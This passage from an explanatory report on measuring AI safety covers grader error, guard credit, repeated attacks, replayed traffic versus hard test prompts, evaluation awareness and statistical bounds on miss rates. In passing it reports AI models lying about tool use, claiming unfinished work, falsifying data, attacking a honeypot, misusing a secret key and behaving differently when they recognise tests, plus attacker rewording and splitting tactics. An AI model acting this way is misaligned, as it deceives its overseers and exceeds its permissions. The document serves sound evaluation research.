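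A poor grader also makes the denominator small, which magnifies every error in the numerator. The denominator equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and at 0 the correction is undefined. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a case, in an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. Sensitivity was 0 and specificity 1, so the numerator and denominator were both zero. In a separate set of 220 conversations, the language model that did the grading wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the developers had never connected those notes to the gate.

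### When a grader meets different outputs

The correction assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new outputs as on the labelled sample. There is little reason to expect this on a challenge set, where acceptable outputs are often refusals or careful answers about dangerous topics, which a grader can easily mistake for failures. In ordinary traffic, most acceptable outputs are about everyday subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets.

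If the grader's specificity is 0.98 on the challenge set but 0.999 in traffic, and it flags 0.15% of traffic, the correct estimate of the failure rate is about 0.06%. Using the challenge-set specificity would give −2.4%. Sensitivity can change too, because a grader that detects explicit instructions for a weapon may miss a long conversation that gradually encourages self-harm.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the outputs in one dataset made safety graders miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. Some graders passed every harmful output when the outputs were designed to deceive them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders' accuracy against human labels depended heavily on the attack, the attacked model and the type of harm.

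A grader's accuracy can vary between models that answer the same questions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. The denominator of the correction for grading error was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so the grader was barely better than guessing on Gemma 3's answers. In one comparison, applying the error rates measured on one model to both made the better model look worse, and the interval excluded the true value. A developer who measures a grader's accuracy on an old model's outputs may therefore misjudge whether the new model is safer.

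### Translation requests and circular labels

Sometimes a grading mistake explains most of a surprising score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on a set of deliberately difficult prompts, where the score is the share of outputs that do not break OpenAI's policies. In the hate category, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, compared with 0.943 for the previous model, so the apparent failure rate more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Such translations do not violate its policies. OpenAI published the original score with a footnote, so readers do not know what the corrected score would be. OpenAI might not have investigated if the error had made the new model look better.

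A guard can get a perfect score when the labels depend on the guard itself. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) used a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates a liquid mixture. A language model proposed new operating targets every five minutes. The guard, a safety gate, simulated the next 30 minutes under each proposal and blocked the proposal if the simulation broke any of nine safety limits.

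The gate's interception and detection rates were both 100% over 1,839 proposals. Rosenthal determined which proposals were unsafe from the safety margins the gate had logged, using the gate's cutoff, so a proposal counted as unsafe exactly when the gate's rule required a block. Rosenthal describes the check as "an audit of log consistency rather than an independent oracle" and does not claim the 100% as a success.

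In some runs the gate let the language model drift slowly away from the correct targets. It allowed each early proposal because that proposal was safe for the next 30 minutes, but together the proposals led out of the safe range. These failures were not counted as misses because each label covered only one proposal. The number of blocks also overstates how often the gate changed a proposal, since 221 of its 590 blocks replaced a proposal with an identical one.

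Labels can be partly circular when guards help create them. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of text and images, combines the verdicts of three existing guards to label requests and responses. It assigns an item to the "safe core" or "unsafe core" only if all three agree. Each of those guards would therefore score 100% on the core items, and similar guards would also have an advantage.

### Messages, conversations and partial answers

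The same outputs can produce very different scores depending on what testers count. Suppose a model writes ten replies in each of 100 conversations. In 20 of the conversations, exactly one reply breaks the policy, and in 4 of those it is the last reply. The share without a violation is 96% if testers grade only the final reply, 80% if they grade whole conversations, and 98% if they grade each reply separately.

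OpenAI uses more than one of these rules in the GPT-5.5 system card. It grades the final response in its standard tests, while for long simulated conversations it reports the share of all the model's messages that comply. The unit of counting also affects the card's results on factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response.

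Testers also need a rule for partial compliance. A model may refuse to write a phishing email but explain which tricks work best, or it may begin a dangerous answer and then stop. If a model fully refuses 360 of 400 harmful requests, partly complies with 28 and fully complies with 12, its blocking rate is 97% if partial answers count as blocks and 90% if they do not. Testers need another rule for empty and irrelevant answers, which cause no harm but may reflect a technical fault or a failure to understand the request. If the model misunderstood the request, a more capable one might answer it in full.

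### Credit for refusals

Many systems put a guard in front of a model that can itself refuse requests. A test of the whole system counts both the guard's blocks and the model's refusals, but people may credit the total to the guard. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (August 2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. When a guard blocked a request, it returned a fixed message and the model never received the request. The researchers could therefore count the guard's blocks by searching for that exact message and use a grader to count the model's refusals.

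They tested one text-only guard with two models, using 100 prompts in each condition. The guard's share of the refusals depended on what it was able to read:

| What the guard read | Guard's share of all refusals |
|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the harmful request was inside an image | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 99% |

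A deployed guard sees only what the attacker sends, so it could never see the plain request behind a disguised one. But test software often stores the two together, so an evaluator can give the guard the plain request by accident.

In another of their tests, two guarded systems refused harmful requests sent as images at similar rates. The first refused all 100 requests, and its guard, which could read images, produced 99 of those refusals. The second refused 91, all of which came from the model rather than its text-only guard. If a developer paired that guard with a model that refused less often, the protection could disappear.

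The guard's share of refusals does not measure how much safety it adds, because the guard acts first and its share includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. For example, a model alone might refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests. With a guard in front, the guard blocks 90, and the model refuses 5 of the remaining 10. The guard's share is 90 of 95, or about 95%, but installing it raised the number of refusals by only 15. Testers need to run the same requests without the guard to measure that increase.

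### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If a guard misses each attempt with probability 3%, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in ten is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%.

The number of attempts allowed can affect the blocking rate more than the quality of the guard does. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), some studies report success on a single attempt, while others count an attack as successful if any of 392 attempts works. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The paper likens comparing these results to comparing two-year survival with a treatment to three-year survival without it.

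The attempts are probably not independent. If the guard always gives the same verdict on the same request, ten identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Even when verdicts vary, some requests are much more likely to get through than others. If the 3% average comes from 6% of requests that succeed half the time and 94% that never succeed, ten attempts at a randomly chosen request have only about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once. Such differences between requests always make the true figure lower than the 26% calculated from the average.

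Attackers who learn from failure push the figure up. They can reword a blocked request, switch languages or split it into harmless-looking parts, and they may learn something about the guard from each block. Their tenth attempt may then be much more likely to succeed than their first. Testers can't tell from a single-attempt miss rate which effect is stronger, so they have to make ten attempts to measure the risk from ten attempts.

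### One bad entry in a catalogue of tools

A similar problem arises when a system has many possible points of failure. AI agents often have access to many tools, and the security software uses a manifest that lists what each tool may read and where its output may go. If the entry for a tool that reads confidential files wrongly permits external sharing, an agent can leak those files even if every other entry is correct.

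Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, compares two ways of counting such errors. If each of *M* entries for confidential sources is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the system blocks a share 1 − *p* of attacks on average. But the chance that the catalogue contains at least one wrong entry is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ.

Karunanithi tested this with simulated catalogues in which 30% of the tools read confidential data and 8% of those tools' entries were wrong. The system blocked about 92% of attacks at every catalogue size, but the share of catalogues with at least one opening rose from 22% with 10 tools to 99% with 200. If errors are independent, keeping that share at 5% would require an error rate per entry roughly inversely proportional to the number of confidential sources.

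Real errors were less independent. Fifteen language models each wrote manifests for 114 real tools, and their entries blocked 89% of attacks on average. Nine of the fifteen catalogues had at least one opening, but with 93 confidential sources and independent errors, practically all should have had one. The mistakes clustered by model because a model that was too permissive with one tool tended to be too permissive with others.

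From a smaller pilot in which the models also saw the written policy, Karunanithi estimates that a catalogue of 200 tools behaves as if it contained about 5 independent decisions instead of 60. At an 8% error rate, about 35% of such catalogues would have an opening, compared with 99% under independence. But the vulnerable catalogues would average about 14 faulty entries each instead of 5. These figures count openings that the security software would permit. The study did not measure how often an attacker would find and use one.

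## Hand-picked test scores compared with failure rates in deployment

OpenAI publishes two kinds of failure rate for its chat models, one from a set of hard conversations and one from replaying ordinary traffic. The GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026 reports harassment failure rates of 17.8% on the hard conversations and about 0.056% on the replayed traffic. The first figure is about 320 times the second, but the two differ in more than the choice of cases.

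The 17.8% is GPT-5.5's failure rate on Challenging Prompts, the test built from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, which OpenAI also calls Production Benchmarks. OpenAI says the test covers several languages and that its conversations usually contain many rounds of messages. A grading model checks whether the tested model's final reply breaks OpenAI's policy, and 82.2% of GPT-5.5's replies passed.

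To get the 0.056% figure, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic with the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. It removed identifying details, deleted the last reply in each conversation, had GPT-5.5 write a new one, and labelled the new replies automatically.

### What the two harassment rates measure

Both rates count single replies, but they divide by different totals. The 17.8% is a share of replies to hard conversations, so it resembles a miss rate. The 0.056% is a prevalence, the share of all replies that violate the policy, and most replies have nothing to do with harassment. The prevalence therefore depends on how often users give the model a chance to fail. If 1 turn in 1,000 gave it that chance, a prevalence of 0.056% would mean that GPT-5.5 failed on 56% of those turns. If 1 turn in 100 did, it would have failed on 5.6%. The low prevalence therefore does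 not show that the model handles real requests for harassment better than the test conversations.

Automatic graders produced both figures, but OpenAI does not say in the card whether it used the same grader and instructions for both. False flags also affect the lower rate more. One false flag per 10,000 harmless replies would add 10 to the estimated 56 violations per 100,000.

Neither figure accounts for the other safety layers, such as filters that block a reply before the user sees it, so OpenAI expects the rate in production to be lower than 0.056%. It also warns that the replay is sometimes significantly biased, because replaying GPT-5.4's traffic with GPT-5.4 itself did not always reproduce the rates measured in production.

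### Replaying 1.3 million conversations

Williams and colleagues tested how well this replay, which they call deployment simulation, predicts what happens after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose user messages at random from conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and delete everything after it.
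2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Grade each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies flagged for each kind is the forecast of its rate in production.
4. After the release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Eleven of the 20 categories are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply.

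The fixed prefix makes the method simple but limits what the simulation can reproduce. People may ask a new model for different things, and a harmful exchange may develop over several turns that the old model would have handled differently. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The sample includes only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It also excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside developers' software.

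Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The team therefore made its final forecasts without seeing the outcome, but not entirely before the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

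### Predicting which rates will rise

Nine categories of disallowed content appear in both the simulation and the Challenging Prompts. Over three successive releases, this gives 27 chances to predict whether a production rate would rise or fall. The 92% and 54% accuracies given earlier cover only the 13 larger changes.

| Change in the production rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
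|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Simulation's advantage came entirely from the larger changes. For smaller ones, both methods were close to guessing.

Three of the six errors that Challenging Prompts made on larger changes concern extremism. Every model scored 100% on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, and Williams and colleagues counted this as wrong. Without those three comparisons, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller gap. It is still reasonable to count the ties against the test, because a test that cannot detect change is of little use for forecasting.

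Only 4 of the 13 larger changes come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. Simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two right. The evidence for simulation is encouraging, but the cases are few and most are retrospective.

A developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 also could not know which rates would later change by a factor of 1.5. For that decision, the results on all 27 comparisons are at least as relevant as the results on only those with larger changes.

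### No common conversion factor

In the GPT-5.4 results, hard test conversations did not exaggerate every failure rate by the same factor, so developers cannot estimate the rates in traffic by dividing all the test rates by one number. The last column divides the test failure rate by the production rate.

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Violations per 100,000 production turns | Ratio |
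|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Among the categories with any test failures, the ratio varies by a factor of 20. A developer who applied the harassment ratio to violence would predict 51 violations per 100,000 turns, nearly four times the actual rate. For sexual content, the same ratio would predict 20, less than a fifth of the actual rate. The ranking also changes, since violence fails more than twice as often as sexual content on the test but causes an eighth as many violations in traffic.

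The ratio for a subject depends on how often users raise it and on how much harder the hand-picked prompts are than ordinary prompts about it. The published figures do not separate these effects. The ratio for violence may be high because few users ask for gory descriptions, or because the test requests for them are unusually difficult.

The zeros are a problem for any multiplier, since zero times anything is zero. They may also reflect small test sets. In July 2026, OpenAI published extremism scores of 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981 for several models, which match 4, 2 and 1 failures in 53 conversations. If the March set was the same size, a model with a true failure rate of 5% would have had no failures about 7% of the time.

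Developers can try to convert test scores to production rates separately for each category. Williams and colleagues fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, to the test and production rates of the three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's production rate from its test score. The prediction for violence was good, at 12.1 against an actual 13.7. For harassment, the line predicted 47.6 against an actual 63.4, closer than the simulation's 36.5. But for non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 against an actual 11.4, while simulation predicted 12.0. Simulation was closer in six of the nine categories. Fitting a line also requires past production rates, and three points are very little data.

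A test can also be a poor guide to the size of an improvement. According to the test scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut failures by 90% on mental health and by 95% on emotional reliance. OpenAI also reports that the update reduced responses that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%, but it doesn't explain in the addendum how it measured this. The test improvements may be larger partly because of how OpenAI chose the cases, since a set built around old failures leaves a new model much room to improve.

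### Where simulation did no better than the old rate

The simplest forecast is that each rate will be the same as it was for the previous model. Overall, simulation was no more accurate than this forecast, although Williams and colleagues had predicted that it would be.

They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If a forecast gives a category the rate *p*, and graders flag *K* of *N* production replies, the score is

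−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

Simulation had the lower (better) score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the old rates. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least as favourable to simulation would occur about 66% of the time.

A few common behaviours dominated that average. For lying about tools, simulation predicted 198.2 cases per 100,000 turns, close to the actual rate of 206.8. The old rate was 65.0, so assuming no change would have given an estimate that was far too low. But simulation predicted only 127.2 cases of fabricated facts when the actual rate was 322.3, and the old rate of 267.7 was much closer.

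The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the production rate was 35.2, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21. The old rate, 11.0, was too low by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how much developers can rely on the method in its current form.

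To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the production rate had to come from chance or the simulation. They also compared replays of old and new prefixes. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation environment, such as tools that behaved differently from those in production. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is good news for the method because engineers can improve the environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

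The evidence that simulation predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts also weakened after a correction. The *p*-value for simulation's advantage was 0.135 with the forecasts registered in March and 0.006 with the improved April forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the team found an error in its calculation of the Challenging Prompts estimates. Correcting it improved those estimates and raised the *p*-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say that this result should not be called confirmatory, even though it is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

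Another correction affected the comparison with the old rates. The team had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the old rate look like a much worse forecast than it was.

Typical errors were much smaller than 21-fold. OpenAI's summary of the work gives a median error factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might appear as 15 or 6.7. That is precise enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one but not to detect a 20% increase.

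### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers, who can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, can use conversations that people have agreed to publish. WildChat is a public collection of a million such conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for consenting to the release of their transcripts.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. On average, the rates of misbehaviour in these replies differed from production rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. When the researchers used the WildChat rates to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

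Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same kind of test on five models and 19 categories. Their rates include the effect of OpenAI's full set of safety layers, unlike the rates in the system cards. The correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. WildChat data can therefore be used to distinguish behaviours that occur once in 1,000 replies from those that occur once in 100,000, but often not behaviours whose rates are much closer together.

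The method was least accurate on behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done. Errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so the sample gives a model few chances to misreport a long task. These errors matter because current models use tools and carry out long tasks much more than the models of 2023 did.

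Sheahan and Carroll also found a case in which artificial tests and ordinary conversations ranked models in almost the same order. They had models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both sets, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order.

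This agreement shows that hand-designed tests can sometimes rank models much as ordinary prompts do. Comparing 11 models from different developers and periods is easier than predicting changes between successive versions of one model, because the differences are probably larger. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, may drive both scores. If so, the agreement would be weak evidence about the rare, serious failures that Petri targets. They had no production rates for the other developers' models, so they could not check whether either ranking was right in deployment.

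### Later system cards

In March 2026, before the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies in deployment would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4. The estimate had the right order of magnitude, but it was below GPT-5.2's measured rate of 56.0, so it predicted a decrease when the rate actually rose.

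OpenAI's next card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, has no such check of the corresponding estimate for GPT-5.5. It says that changes to the simulation made the new production rates incomparable with the April estimates. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, compared with 56 for GPT-5.5. Because the simulation changed, this difference is not evidence of a sixfold improvement.

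Scores on hard tests also change over time. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 0.981 on a test of long mental-health conversations with simulated users. In July, it scored 0.820 under the same heading, so its apparent failure rate rose from 1.9% to 18%. OpenAI warns that models, policies, graders and test sets change between system cards, and that readers should compare only scores from the same table.

The two methods pointed to different possible problems with GPT-5.6 Sol. On Challenging Prompts, it scored 0.708 for gore (the category previously called violence), down from 0.800 for GPT-5.5. Simulation found no significant change in gore but predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, even though the test score for sexual content had improved slightly. Simulation also predicted about 40% fewer disallowed mental-health responses.

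Neither warning is strong. The gore scores of all seven models in the table are consistent with a test set of 65 conversations. If the set was that size, Sol failed 19 and GPT-5.5 failed 13. A difference of six could easily be due to chance, though two smaller GPT-5.6 models did even worse. For the simulation, OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so it could expect up to one false alarm among ten unchanged categories. We would need production rates for GPT-5.6 to tell which method gave the better warning.

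In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the card, thezvi welcomed the shift towards production traffic, arguing that hateful replies to adversarial prompts matter little if they are rare in practice. This reasoning is sensible for offensive text, where one reply usually does limited harm, but less convincing for help with a mass-casualty weapon, where a single failure could be a disaster.

OpenAI has since applied simulation to agents as well. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results from hard tests and from replayed internal coding tasks. One test used very difficult hacking exercises with a honeypot, a planted target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In a replay of 54,218 ordinary tasks, graders flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of Sol's runs and 0.063% of Astra's.

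Both results favour Astra, but someone who saw only the honeypot test might think the problem had disappeared. In the replay, Astra still had 34 serious flags, including one for taking a service's secret key and using it to read messages without clear permission. It also searched for credentials more often than Sol did. The honeypot test covers only one of the many kinds of overreach that can occur in ordinary work.

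### Models that recognise tests

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. If it behaves more carefully, the test will understate how often it fails in deployment. Choosing hard cases usually has the opposite effect, so a single test score can contain both errors.

Williams and colleagues gave full transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The conventional tests included coding benchmarks, mathematics questions and artificial situations designed to tempt a model into deception. The copy often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py.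 In many of the production conversations it mislabelled as tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about being tested during a task, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the alignment tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of production samples.

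The conventional tests in this experiment did not include Challenging Prompts. Challenging Prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says tests derived from production traffic do not have this problem. Evaluation awareness therefore probably explains little of the gap between GPT-5.5's two harassment rates. It is a greater concern for prompts that experts or language models write from scratch.

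Replayed conversations may also be becoming easier for models to recognise as tests. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original runs came from a mixture of models, so some of this difference may be due to the models rather than the replay. After OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore did not explain Astra's advantage, but a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

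Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found much higher rates of test awareness in its own artificial environments. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because test awareness was high and the testing period was short.

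### What one developer's figures can support

All the paired test and production rates above come from OpenAI's own models, logs and graders. They show that no common factor converts scores on hard tests into deployment rates, since one clear counterexample is enough to rule that out. The ratios may not hold for another company, because its users may ask for different things and its testers may choose harder or easier cases.

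They also cover only one kind of hand-picked test. Challenging Prompts consist of past failures, and some categories seem to have only a few dozen conversations. A larger test with a different selection rule might predict changes better. The 27 comparisons are not independent, because the same nine categories recur and each of the two middle models appears in two of the three transitions.

The same graders score replies from simulation and production, which makes the comparison fairer because a constant grading error affects both rates. But a successful forecast then predicts how many replies the graders will flag, which may differ from the number of harmful replies. If the graders miss a subtle kind of manipulation, both rates will be too low and may still match.

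The model could also fail more often on the excluded traffic, and accurate forecasts for the included users would not show this. People who plan to misuse a model may be less willing to share their conversations, and software built by outside developers may send quite different requests.

Williams and colleagues had an interest in showing that their method works, and outsiders cannot check the private conversations. Their results are more credible because they registered the hypotheses and scoring rules in advance, published the failed comparison with the old rates, and corrected two mistakes even though both corrections weakened their case. They also encourage other developers to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour in deployment. This would be the first test of whether the WildChat results extend beyond the company whose older models produced the data.

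## Estimating or bounding the deployment miss rate

Replaying real conversations requires access to private logs, and a replay cannot measure failures too rare to appear in it. Developers can sometimes estimate the deployment miss rate from test cases instead, but only if they also know something about deployment, such as how often each kind of harmful request occurs. With less information, they may still be able to calculate an upper bound on the miss rate.

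### Reweighting test results

Divide harmful requests into kinds, such as blatant and subtle. For each kind *k*, let *p*ₖ be its share of the test set, *q*ₖ its share of harmful requests in deployment, and *m*ₖ the guard's miss rate on it. The deployment miss rate is the sum of *q*ₖ*m*ₖ over all kinds. Multiplying and dividing each term by *p*ₖ gives

Σ *q*ₖ*m*ₖ = Σ *p*ₖ × (*q*ₖ/*p*ₖ) × *m*ₖ.

To compute the right-hand side, testers score each miss as 1 and each block as 0, multiply each score by the density ratio *q*ₖ/*p*ₖ for that kind of request, and average the results over the test set.

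Consider again the guard that misses 1% of blatant requests and 40% of subtle ones. On a test set of 360 blatant and 40 subtle requests, its expected miss rate is 4.9%. If 70% of harmful requests in deployment are subtle, the density ratio is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, for blatant requests and 0.7/0.1, or 7, for subtle ones. The reweighted miss rate is

0.9 × 1/3 × 1% + 0.1 × 7 × 40% = 28.3%.

Reweighting works only if every kind of harmful request that occurs in deployment can appear in the test set and the testers know the density ratios or estimate them well. If 5% of harmful requests in deployment belong to kinds that the test set cannot contain, the test results don't measure the guard's performance on them, and the overall miss rate can differ by 5 percentage points depending on whether the guard blocks all or none of them.

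The kinds also have to be narrow enough that test requests of each kind are as hard to detect as real ones. If the testers' subtle requests are harder to detect than the subtle requests in deployment, 40% is the wrong miss rate for that kind, and changing the kind's weight won't correct it. Narrower kinds reduce this problem but leave fewer test cases in each and more ratios to estimate.

Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, where *w* is the weight of each case:

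(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

In the example, the 400 weights add up to 400 and their squares add up to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 400²/2,000, or 80. The estimate depends mostly on the 40 subtle requests, which carry 70% of the total weight. Its 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 400 requests drawn at random from deployment.

The rule ignores where the misses occur, so it can be too pessimistic. Suppose a challenge set has 120 blatant and 280 subtle requests, while only 10% of harmful requests in deployment are subtle. The effective sample size is 147, but the margin of error is 1.7 points, slightly better than the 2.1 points for 400 random requests. The extra subtle requests help because the guard's verdicts vary most on them.

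When the ratios are unknown, developers can estimate them by training a classifier to tell test cases from deployment cases. If the classifier gives a request a probability *c* of coming from deployment, the request's estimated density ratio is proportional to *c*/(1 − *c*). The constant of proportionality cancels when the testers divide by the sum of the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues kept *c* between 0.01 and 0.99 for one type of classifier, because it sometimes gave a probability of 1, which made the weight infinite.

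In principle, this method needs only unlabelled traffic. But because harmful requests are so rare, the classifier would learn mainly to separate harmful messages from harmless ones, and would learn little about which kinds of harmful request are common.

### Bounds without exact weights

Developers may be able to bound the density ratios even if they cannot estimate them. If no kind of harmful request is more than *G* times as frequent in deployment as in the test set, no miss can count more than *G* times, so

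deployment miss rate ≤ *G* × test miss rate.

With a test miss rate of 2% and *G* = 5, the deployment miss rate is at most 10%. It reaches 10% only if every miss belongs to a kind that is exactly five times as frequent in deployment as in the test set. The α/*p* bound is the special case *G* = 1/*p*, because cases in a subset that makes up a share *p* of traffic are 1/*p* times as frequent within the subset as in traffic overall.

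The 2% in this calculation is the true miss rate in the source of the test cases. If testers drew 400 cases at random from a defined source and the guard missed 8, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3.6%, and the bound for deployment rises to about 18%. The value of *G* has to come from evidence about deployment. If developers pick 5 only because it seems cautious, the deployment bound rests on a guess.

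A different bound uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of cases. For a list of kinds, it equals half the sum of |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|. Since the misses are one such set of cases,

deployment miss rate ≤ test miss rate + total-variation distance.

The two bounds suit different shifts. The table shows both bounds applied to the test set with 10% subtle requests and a 4.9% miss rate. In the last row, the guard misses every request of the new kind.

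| Harmful requests in deployment | Actual miss rate | Ratio bound | Total-variation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% subtle | 8.8% | 9.8% (*G* = 2) | 14.9% |
| 70% subtle | 28.3% | 34.3% (*G* = 7) | 64.9% |
| 3% of a new kind, the rest as in the test set | 7.8% | None | 7.9% |

The ratio bound is tighter when familiar kinds of cases become more or less common, because it multiplies a small miss rate. It fails when a new kind appears, because the density ratio is then infinite. The total-variation bound still works then if new kinds are rare.

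*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a paper on language models that may decline to answer, proves the same kind of bound for a calibrated threshold. If calibration limits the error rate to α, the expected error rate after a shift is at most α plus the total-variation distance. For example, a 5% limit and a distance of 10% give a bound of 15%, which again applies to the average over calibration sets. The proof also works if the total-variation distance is replaced by a smaller quantity, the largest increase in the error rate that the shift causes at any threshold.

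These distances are hard to measure. Hand-written requests almost never match real ones word for word, so the distance between the exact texts is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Developers could instead compare just the guard's scores on the two groups, but they would need a representative sample of harmful requests from deployment, and with that sample they could measure the miss rate directly.

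### Weighted conformal prediction

Reweighting can also restore the guarantee from conformal prediction when deployment differs from calibration in a known way. Tibshirani and colleagues give each calibration case a weight equal to its density ratio and include the weight of the new case. For a guard, their method amounts to choosing the least strict threshold at which

(weight of missed calibration requests + weight of the new request) / (weight of all calibration requests + weight of the new request) ≤ α.

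If every weight is 1, this becomes the ordinary rule, (misses + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

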